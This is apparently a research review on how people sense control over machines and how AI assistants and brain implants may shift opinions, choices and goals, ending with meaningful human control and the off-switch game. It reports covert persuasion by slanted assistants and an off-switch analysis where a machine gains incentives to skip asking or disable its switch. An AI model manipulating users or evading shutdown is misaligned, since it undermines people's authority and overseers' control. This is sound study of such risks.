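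On some trials the cursor moved at random, with no connection to brain activity. People still said they had controlled it on 39% of these trials on average, though individuals differed widely. Again, they mostly said so when the cursor happened to move the right way.

The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't learn the task, so accuracy may have varied too little to explain much. The participants were also beginners, and people with years of practice might be better at sensing whether their own command had worked.

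### When the feeling follows real control

*How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, by Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), seems to suggest instead that people can partly sense how much control they have. Participants learned to make a robotic hand press a key by imagining a movement of their right hand. The researchers never told them how accurately the decoder had read their brain activity in training, yet those with more accurate decoders felt more in control. Accuracy accounted for about 19% of the variation in felt control in the first study and 9% in the second.

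The two findings are compatible. The robotic hand carried out only the decoder's commands, so a better decoder made the hand move more often when its user wanted, and users could see this. In the cursor experiment, the researchers broke the link between the brain signal and the result, and the feeling of control followed the result. The feeling is therefore a fairly good measure of control over a machine that only carries out commands, but a poor one when the machine can reach the right result by means other than the user's commands, as a copilot can.

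Caspar and colleagues also asked people to estimate the time between the key press and a tone. On average, the estimates were the same whether people used their own finger or the robotic hand. But at the shortest delay, people gave lower estimates for their own finger (210 milliseconds against 290), and at the longest delay they gave higher ones (624 against 541). The study had no trials in which something other than the person triggered the key press, so it can't show how strong a sense of agency the robotic hand produced. In the second study, felt control and the time estimates were only weakly related, with a correlation of about −0.11, so each would explain about 1% of the variation in the other.

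*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) compared voluntary and involuntary movements in a 27-year-old man with tetraplegia who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. A decoder worked out which of four hand movements he was attempting, and a sleeve on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce it. He perceived the movements he triggered as starting about a tenth of a second earlier, relative to their true start, than movements the sleeve produced at random.

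In another experiment, a screen covered his hand and displayed a virtual one in its place. His real hand and the virtual hand could each make the movement he had attempted or its opposite, so he might try to open his hand, feel it close, and see it open. After each trial, the researchers asked whether he had generated the movement. He consistently said yes when both hands did what he had attempted and no when both did the opposite.

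When the two hands moved differently, his answers varied, and it made little difference which one moved correctly. His answers were related to the timing of a rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before the movement. This suggests that the feeling of control depends partly on the state of the brain before any result arrives. The evidence is a correlation, and he was the only participant with an implant, though the researchers found a similar pattern in healthy people.

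### Feeling control that was never there

Other researchers have given people only the appearance of control. Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, led people to believe that they were controlling an extra virtual hand with their brain activity. The hand was not connected to their brains, but it made the correct movement 80% of the time. Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues (2021), in *Mine Works Better*, conclude from this and similar work that users attribute most successes to their own mental effort, whether or not they have any control.

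Ziadeh and colleagues also describe a study by Vlek and colleagues, which found that people felt agency when they had no control. In another study they describe, Alimardani and colleagues had people operate a robotic body and added false successes to their real ones. Users rated their control at 3.1 out of 7 when 80% of their attempts succeeded, and at 4.6 when false successes raised the apparent success rate to 90%.

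In a study by Bertoni and colleagues, thirty healthy people used a virtual hand that they controlled in only a third of the trials. They didn't notice, and rated their control at 5.75 out of 9 when they had no control and 5.57 when they did. The comparison isn't exact, because people chose when to move in the trials they controlled and followed a cue in the others. The researchers included the controlled trials only to keep participants believing they were in control.

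A cue makes control much easier to fake, because it reveals when the person will try to move and sometimes which movement they will attempt. If people instead chose between left and right by secretly tossing a coin, a hand with no access to their brain activity would match their choice half the time, and would have only about a 5% chance of matching it in at least eight trials out of ten. People could therefore detect a fake by making choices it can't predict. But most people have no reason to suspect a device that seems to work, so they would be unlikely to test it this way.

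Some people do doubt that they are in control. *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand* reports that 21 people had average agency scores of 1.59 with real feedback, 0.78 with false feedback and −0.35 with reversed feedback. Only the score with real feedback reached the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a sense of agency. However, the difference between the real and false feedback scores could have been due to chance.

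People also notice when a machine works badly. Tarara, Przybył and colleagues (2025), in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, tested a cheap headset that did not reliably distinguish between imagined movements. The seven users reported only partial or low control and credited their successes partly to the computer. People are more likely to misjudge their control when the machine works well.

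False successes can also affect how well people control the machine later. Ziadeh and colleagues report a study by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup in which flattering feedback helped people who had been doing poorly but impaired the performance of those who had been doing well. Anyone in the second group who judged their skill by the feedback could have thought they were improving.

### Help that people notice and help that they don't

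People sometimes feel their control decline as a machine takes over. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had participants watch for aircraft on a collision course in a simulated flight task with different autopilot settings. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. At higher levels, the computer took over more of these steps, until participants only watched. The more the computer did, the longer participants judged the interval between the button press and the message that the conflict was over, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Their interval judgments were also related to how much control they said they had.

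The participants could see which steps the computer had taken over. Help within a single movement is harder to notice. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer helped people point at targets with a mouse. Mild help did not weaken binding, although people knew they were getting it. Stronger help weakened binding significantly, even when the computer did exactly what people intended. In a similar experiment with a joystick, binding weakened as the computer took more control, but only on trials when people missed the target. If binding does measure agency, people who succeed at a task can fail to notice that they have lost control.

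Help from a computer can even make people feel more in control than they do without it. Wen and colleagues describe a game in which people steered a dot towards a goal, with a delay that made this difficult. When the computer ignored their mistaken commands, they did better and felt more in control than when it obeyed every command. Another group later found the same effect in players who knew about the help. The players had less control over the dot's movements but did better at reaching the goal, so their feeling of control was accurate about the goal but misleading about the movements. This is harmless as long as the software is designed for the goal the player has. If a player had wanted to explore the edge of the screen, the same software would have treated those commands as mistakes.

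The results for vehicles are mixed. In one driving simulator, the car corrected the steering only when it was leaving the road, but drivers still felt less in control than when they drove unaided. Wen and colleagues suggest that the drivers could easily tell when the system intervened. For operators of a remote-controlled construction machine, a system that blended their own path with an ideal one improved performance and kept their sense of agency close to its level under manual control. Their sense of agency was much weaker when the system moved the machine towards its goal without following their path.

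Wen and colleagues want designers of driving automation to preserve the driver's sense of agency, partly for safety. People pay more attention to things they feel they control, so a driver who feels like a passenger may react slowly in an emergency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a related proposal that operators struggle when automation fails partly because they have lost their sense of agency.

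But designers can increase the feeling of control without giving people any more control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials the circle stopped automatically, whatever they did, and the researchers had told them to expect such trials. In half of these trials, the circle flashed when they pressed the key. The flash played no part in stopping the circle, yet people felt more responsible for the stop when they saw it. A similar signal in a car might keep the driver attentive, but it would also make it harder for the driver to notice that the brake pedal no longer had any effect.

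### How a machine could preserve the feeling

The experiments suggest that people feel in control mainly when the result matches what they expected or intended. Having control usually produces such a match, so the feeling is usually right. A machine can also produce the match by predicting what the person wants or by influencing what they expect.

The robot arm that always brings the cup, and so gets 90% of requests right, is an example of prediction. When the user wants the phone, they notice that the arm has brought the wrong object but may blame a weak signal. An arm that followed the user's signal and read it correctly 90% of the time would fail just as often, but it would fail on requests for both objects. To tell the two arms apart, the user would have to keep track of which requests failed or ask for the phone several times in a row.

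A machine could influence a person's expectations by announcing or suggesting an outcome and then producing it. The experiment with spoken instructions shows that hearing about a movement in advance can be enough to produce some feeling of control over it. Wen and colleagues also describe a task in which two people used joysticks to keep a cursor on a moving target. People felt more agency when their partner cooperated and the cursor moved predictably, even if its movement didn't match their own joystick movements.

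This extrapolates from short, simple tasks. Most participants were healthy volunteers, many samples were small, and researchers usually set the goals. Someone who lives with a machine for months has many more chances to notice a loss of control, but also has more time to get used to the machine and stop checking. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. They also measured control over movements and simple events, so they provide little evidence on whether people would notice losing control of a higher-level goal, such as how they spend their evenings.

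### Defending a choice they did not make

Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, bear more directly on goals. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

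Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps, even counting those they mentioned afterwards. Many then explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some cited features that only that face had.

People missed these swaps more often than they missed a reversed cursor. People moving the cursor had a direction in mind as they watched it, whereas people looking at the photographs had already chosen, and either face was a plausible choice. The people choosing photographs also had little at stake and no reason to expect a trick. Someone who asked for one medicine and received another would probably look more closely.

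Choice blindness also extends to opinions. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey about moral questions, on a form that secretly reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When participants read their answers back, 69% missed at least one of the changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. The 69% includes people who noticed one change but missed the other, so it isn't the rate at which people missed any given change.

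No AI system made the swaps in these experiments, but an assistant that acts for someone could create the same situation by mistake. Suppose a user compares two hotels, prefers the quieter one, and asks the assistant to book it, but the assistant books the other and presents it as the user's choice. The user may accept the booking and sincerely explain what they liked about that hotel. So asking users whether they are happy with a choice, or why they made it, is a poor way to find out whether it was theirs. The researchers could detect the swaps because they knew what each person had originally chosen, and the hotel user would need a similar record, made before the assistant acted.

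## Whether people's goals change under machine influence

To show that a machine has changed someone's goals, researchers need a record of those goals from before the person started using it. Without one, they can easily mistake a smaller change for a change of goal. Suppose a woman who wants to become a nurse talks to a chatbot every day. She might come to believe that nurses are badly paid, which is a change of opinion, or put off applying for a nursing course, which is a change of choice. Her goal has changed if she stops wanting to be a nurse and still doesn't want it months after she has given up the chatbot.

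Any of these can happen without the others. If the chatbot gave her the wrong closing date, she would miss the course but still want to be a nurse just as much. If it convinced her about the pay, she might still apply. A lasting change of goal can also be good, and whether she would endorse it is a separate question from whether it happened.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

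People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue its side. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side, so the effect didn't come simply from people accepting text to finish quickly.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The effect size, *d*, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person with the favourable assistant would be at about the 59th percentile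 of the unaided group.

Jakesch and colleagues measured this change in opinion minutes after participants finished writing. They asked participants about their earlier opinions only at the end of the study, because asking beforehand might have committed them to a position. Even those answers leaned slightly toward the assistant's slant, so people's memory of what they used to think is a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

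Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant argued against their view, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% when it agreed with them. Their posts favored the assistant's position from the first sentence, so good arguments building up over time can't fully explain the effect. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. If so, an assistant that helps someone write a job application might affect which job they think they want, but the experiment didn't test this.

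Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, registered their methods and predictions in advance, then ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

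Warning participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, nor did telling them afterwards. But warnings do work in some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had told people that its training data favoured the party they opposed. That warning gave them a reason to distrust an open argument, but a suggestion that completes a person's own sentence may be harder to resist.

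### More capable persuaders

Opinions that people form in conversation with an AI system can last. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed either that theory or, as a control, an unrelated topic with GPT-4. Arguing with the model about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, which most people would call an improvement, and the reduction was still there two months later.

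In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Larger models were more persuasive on average, though training or instructing a model to persuade made more difference than size. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

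*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This comparison alone doesn't show how fast AI persuasiveness is growing, but together with the earlier results on model size, it supports the claim that influence grows with capability.

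Giving away money shows a changed choice, and it costs more than ticking a box in a survey. But a donor may have cared about the cause for years and only needed to be asked. To show a changed goal, the researchers would have to find that people who had never cared about the cause were still giving months later, without a reminder.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Their paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) describes three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and a wrong one to others.

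People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when its answer was right, and 15 points lower when its answer was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered people's accuracy even though the researchers paid them for each correct answer and told them after each problem whether they had got it right.

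These experiments measured immediate changes in people's choices. The participants' goal of solving the problem presumably stayed the same throughout, especially when they were earning money for it. The experiments therefore belong with studies of automation bias, in which people pursue their own goal badly because they trust a faulty machine.

Findings about how readily people accept a machine's answers to puzzles would bear on goals if people accepted its advice about what to want just as readily. A puzzle has a correct answer that can expose a mistake, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to give up nursing may never get such a clear correction.

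### Goals that a machine wrote

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing goals themselves. In early 2026, the researchers recruited 470 Americans who had made no New Year's resolutions and asked them to write at least 100 words about the past year. Some then wrote three personal goals. The others received three goals that the language model GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and copied them word for word so that both groups typed.

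The researchers had a second AI model score the goals on a common checklist for being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. The machine's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5 and the people's own averaged 3.70. Human raters who checked a sample also preferred the machine's goals.

People nevertheless felt much less ownership of the machine's goals, averaging 4.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.22 for people who had written their own goals (*d* = 1.38). They also felt less committed, at 4.53 against 6.05 (*d* = 1.19). These differences are several times larger than the opinion shifts in Jakesch and colleagues' co-writing study. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their general abilities than among confident people.

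Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 73% had acted on at least two, compared with 47% of those with machine-written goals. The first group also remembered their goals more accurately. The machine group's sense of ownership had barely changed, at 4.23, so people had not gradually made the goals their own.

This is evidence against the fear that a machine can give someone a new goal just by phrasing it well. Still, nearly half of the machine group reported acting on at least two goals that they hadn't written. The model had drawn on their own reflections, so they might have acted on some of these goals anyway. A group without goals would have shown how many, but the study didn't include one.

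The procedure also made the machine's authorship obvious, because people received finished goals that they couldn't edit. In the co-writing experiments, participants mixed suggestions with their own words and mostly didn't notice the influence. A goal formed this way might feel like their own, and in the study by Chi and colleagues, that feeling accounted for about a third of the difference in who acted. An assistant that helps people write their goals might therefore change what they pursue more than one that gives them finished goals.

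This complicates the paper's main recommendation, that people write a first draft of a goal and let the AI system refine it. Doing so would probably preserve their motivation, but it would also make it harder for them to tell which parts of the goal came from the machine.

### Signs of influence in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead researchers work at Anthropic. They regard people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

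A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for distorted beliefs meant, for example, that the assistant had confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, it meant the user systematically left moral decisions to the assistant, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

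Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

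The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, which would be about 720 and 270 conversations out of 1.5 million. They found no distorted value judgements.

In the cases of distorted action, people had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me". Their choice had changed, but their regret suggests that the goal behind it survived, because they still judged the message by their own standard. People with distorted beliefs mostly kept those beliefs, and some ended relationships as a result, so both their opinions and their choices had changed.

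Of the three, a distorted value judgement would be the closest to a changed goal. The absence of cases is only weak reassurance, because the method mostly depended on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. It would tend to miss people whose values had really changed, since they would not see a problem to mention.

The rates are also rough because the test of Claude's ratings was lenient. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

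In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief, though not those with signs of regret. This fits the concern that scoring a machine on satisfaction can reward it for influencing people. However, the researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

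### An implant that gives advice

A machine that is with a person all day has more opportunity to affect how that person lives. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 people in an Australian trial of an implant for epilepsy that drugs could not control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a hand-held device warned the person when a seizure was likely. The implant did not stimulate the brain, so it could affect people's decisions only through the information it gave them.

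Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. One woman said "it became me" and felt that she had found herself through the device. She could bake and take a bath safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. Another patient ignored the device's warnings and carried on as before.

A third patient had coped with epilepsy since she was 16 partly by pretending she didn't have it. The device was always beeping and showing red, which made her feel ill all the time and different from everyone else. She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and became depressed.

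For most of these patients, the clearest change was in their choices. The woman who felt she had found herself had presumably always wanted to bake and bathe safely, and the device removed an obstacle. Her view of herself changed more than her goals appear to have. Gilbert and colleagues stress that six interviews can't represent patients in general, and that a patient's account alone doesn't prove that it is accurate.

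Jessica Hamzelou reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that Rita Leggett, a participant in this trial, had to have her implant removed against her wishes when the company behind it ran out of money. Leggett and her husband had tried to buy the device and were willing to remortgage their house. She said that she never felt as safe again. Her confidence had depended on the device, and she still wanted it after it was removed. That wish is a new goal of a kind, though people who lose access to an effective drug also want it back.

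### Asking a patient with the stimulator off

Deep brain stimulation can change what people want without giving them new information, because its electrical pulses act directly on the brain. In a Dutch medical journal in 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who could move much better with his stimulator on, but became manic and ran up debts. Drugs for the mania didn't help. With the stimulator off, he was calm and understood what had happened, but he was too disabled to leave his bed. His doctors found no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

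A patient's doctors judged him competent to decide while his stimulator was off, so they asked him then. He could live in a nursing home with it off or in a psychiatric hospital with it on, and he chose the hospital.

The case is unusually informative because the doctors could remove the machine's influence and question the same man. The stimulator had changed how he behaved and apparently what he wanted, but both the mania and the change in his wants went away when they turned it off.

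The doctors asked the patient to decide with the stimulator off, when the machine was not influencing him. That seems right, but he wasn't in a neutral state either, because he was severely disabled, which may have made any escape attractive. He was also choosing a state in which he would have much less insight and could hardly be trusted to reconsider his choice. For him to keep authority over the decision, his doctors would have had to switch the stimulator off from time to time and ask him again.

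Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities. Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018). They found a growing number of theoretical papers on such changes, but few first-hand studies of patients. They concluded that much of the debate was based on speculation and single cases, although they still considered the possibility a serious ethical concern.

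Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and 18 to 24 months after it. Their movement had improved greatly, but 19 described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Only nine of the 16 who had been working before the operation went back to work.

The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. In a study by Catharine Lewis and colleagues (2015), six of 27 patients noticed a change in their personality a year after surgery, while ten of 23 caregivers noticed one in the patient. Patients may overlook changes in themselves, or caregivers may mistake a healthier person's independence for a new personality.

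Even a real change may have a cause other than the pulses. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it both affect mood and motivation, and doctors often reduce the drugs after surgery. Someone who can suddenly move again may also reconsider a job or a marriage for good reasons. Gilbert and colleagues mention a study of 17 patients in which those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards. The reaction therefore seems to depend partly on how the person related to the illness beforehand.

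### The missing measurement

In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026), eight people used a tool that asks about their intentions before it produces an image, story or video. One participant chose from the tool's options at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted "in the first place", and nobody had written down their original goal.

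Most studies of machine influence have a similar gap, or they never test people after taking the machine away:

| Evidence | Main change | Later test without the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinion | Only straight after the task |
| Costello and colleagues | Opinion | Two months later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Opinion; donations | One month later, for opinions |
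| Shaw and Nave | Choice | None |
| Chi and colleagues | Weaker pursuit of machine-written goals | Two weeks later |
| Sharma and colleagues | Opinion and choice | None |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Choice and self-image | None in the interviews reported |
| Leentjens and colleagues | Wants and behaviour | Yes, and the mania had gone |
| Schüpbach and colleagues | Work and self-image | None |

Longer trials of chatbots have mostly measured things other than people's goals. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists several trials, lasting between three and 12 weeks, that tracked outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and feelings of intimacy. The paper calls for studies that follow people's behaviour over much longer periods, and notes that participants who know researchers are recording their chats may behave differently.

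In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) conjecture that repeated use of a chatbot can narrow the questions people ask and raise their confidence without giving them better evidence. They call this drift, which they define as a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to record the baseline before the drift began.

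Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose that AI systems at work keep an explicit map of each person's goals, separating those the person has endorsed from those the system has only inferred. They also propose using these maps to study how AI assistance affects what people pursue over time. But the map would be updated continuously, so it could change along with the person's goals. A study would need a copy made at the start that neither the person nor the system could edit.

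A simple experiment could test whether using an assistant changes people's goals. Researchers would ask people what they want from the next few years and have them make some choices that require giving up time or money. Half, chosen at random, would then use an assistant for six months while the others went without. Afterwards, everyone would spend a month or two without it before answering the same questions and making the same choices. Because people's goals change anyway, the evidence of influence would be the difference between the groups.

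About 400 people per group would be enough for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a *d* of 0.2 (the number needed is about 16/*d*²). The researchers would have to recruit about 570 per group if participants dropped out at the rate that Chi and colleagues saw over two weeks, or 800 if half dropped out. It would be harder to find people who had not already been using AI systems for years, and to persuade half of them to go without for another six months.

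## Which conditions keep the person in control of goals

A trial like that would take most of a year, and designers and lawmakers have to decide sooner. Researchers have proposed conditions that should protect a person's authority over goals, but few have tested whether they work.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two requirements. They argued that keeping a person "in the loop" guarantees little, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on.

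Their first requirement, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. They give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The robot that always brings the cup fails in a similar way, because it would bring the cup even if the user wanted the phone.

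The second requirement is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody meets both parts.

Researchers can test tracking directly by changing the person's reasons and checking whether the machine's behaviour changes too. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that users keep authority over their own goals, because the relevant reasons may belong to someone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while following the reasons of a designer or legislator instead of its operator's. That makes sense for a car that obeys the speed limit when its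 driver is late, but it is less reassuring for a news feed that closely follows the aims of the company that runs it.

Their account also loses a safeguard from the theory of moral responsibility they based it on. That theory, by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires the process behind a decision to be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and strong nudging. The version for machines instead requires that somebody understand the system. A machine could therefore change what its user wants, reliably track the new wants, and still meet the account's conditions if its designers understood what it was doing and accepted responsibility.

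### Measuring control behind the wheel

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such control with 24 people in a driving simulator. The drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with help from automated steering. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without alerting the driver, and would have hit them if the driver hadn't intervened. In half of these runs, the driver and the computer turned the wheel together. In the other half, they traded control. A firm enough push on the wheel gave the driver sole control until about a second after they stopped pushing.

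After each run, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what happened on the road, but found only one. The more the driver and the computer pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This result (*p* = 0.001) is strong enough to survive a correction for the risk of a chance finding among 15 tests.

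Another statistically significant link (*p* = 0.014) ran opposite to the prediction. Drivers tended to feel more in control when they reacted more slowly to the failure and so left the motorcyclist in danger for longer. This result would not survive the same correction, so it may be due to chance.

The car followed a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so it had no understanding of the driver. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't show that the conditions for meaningful human control have been met. Their study also had too few drivers to rule out weaker links. But for now, neither the ratings nor the driving data can show that a driver has meaningful control.

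### Feeling the machine's command as a force

When the driver and the computer turn the wheel together, the driver feels the computer's command as a force and can resist it. Engineers call this haptic shared control. In a simple version, the wheel behaves as if a spring connected it to the angle the computer prefers:

force = stiffness × (computer's angle − actual angle)

The computer pulls harder the more the driver's steering differs from its own, so drivers can feel which way it is steering before the car has moved far. They can also overpower it, as long as the designer keeps the force well below a person's strength. The joystick user in the study by Nikolaidis and colleagues could not overpower the computer.

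In George and colleagues' study, drivers using haptic shared control reacted to the failure sooner, used less peak force and stayed further from a collision than when they traded control. They also took over more often. However, the researchers counted reactions and takeovers differently in the two modes, which may account for part of the difference. The traded version also had no warning sounds or takeover requests, which made it a weak baseline. Drivers tended to rate the haptic version higher for control, safety and trust, but the researchers treat those comparisons as exploratory.

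Constant guidance can also make people rely on it. In 2015, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter had 32 people drive in a simulator with several kinds of haptic steering, then switched the guidance off without warning. Continuous guidance kept drivers closest to the centre of the lane, but they steered worse for a short time after losing it. Guidance that acted only when the car strayed too far from the centre did not have this after-effect.

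Haptic control also requires the user to push back physically, which many users of brain-computer interfaces can't do. It mainly protects sub-goals, because a driver can feel through the wheel which way the car is about to turn, but not that they have chosen the wrong destination. Advice gives a person even less to resist, because a writer who accepts a slanted suggestion doesn't feel any pull from the opinion behind it.

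### A machine that gains by being overruled

Another approach is to give the machine an objective that human correction helps it achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that tries to maximise what a person values but is uncertain what that is. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for the person.

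Suppose an assistant could send an email for its user. It estimates a 70% chance that sending it is worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance that sending it is worth −20. Sending the email immediately has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the assistant asks first and the user blocks every bad email, the expected value is 7. Giving the user a veto therefore raises the expected value by 6.

The benefit shrinks if the user makes mistakes or the assistant is nearly certain:

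| Assistant's estimate that the email is good | User's decisions | Value of sending at once | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Always right | 1 | 7 |
| 70% | Wrong 20% of the time | 1 | 4.4 |
| 70% | Approves everything | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | Always right | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 99% | Wrong 20% of the time | 9.7 | 7.9 |

At 99%, asking is better for the assistant only if the user is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the user approves everything, the assistant has no reason to ask, and if asking takes any time, it does better by sending the email without asking. Approval fatigue could therefore remove the incentive to ask, which was supposed to keep people in charge.

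Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| P(*C*)

Here Δ is the gain from waiting, *μ* is the average estimate and *σ*² measures the uncertainty around it. E[*π*′] is how strongly, on average, the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and P(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty helps only if the person's decisions depend on what is good for them. For example, the researchers say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

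In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a machine more uncertain than its evidence justified made it less useful, and the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. A company that sells such assistants would therefore be tempted to make them more confident.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the analysis to cases where the person and the machine have different information. For example, a sensible user might block an email because they haven't seen a message that makes it urgent. According to the paper, such differences can give the machine new incentives to disable its off switch, and simple attempts to restore its incentive to defer may backfire.

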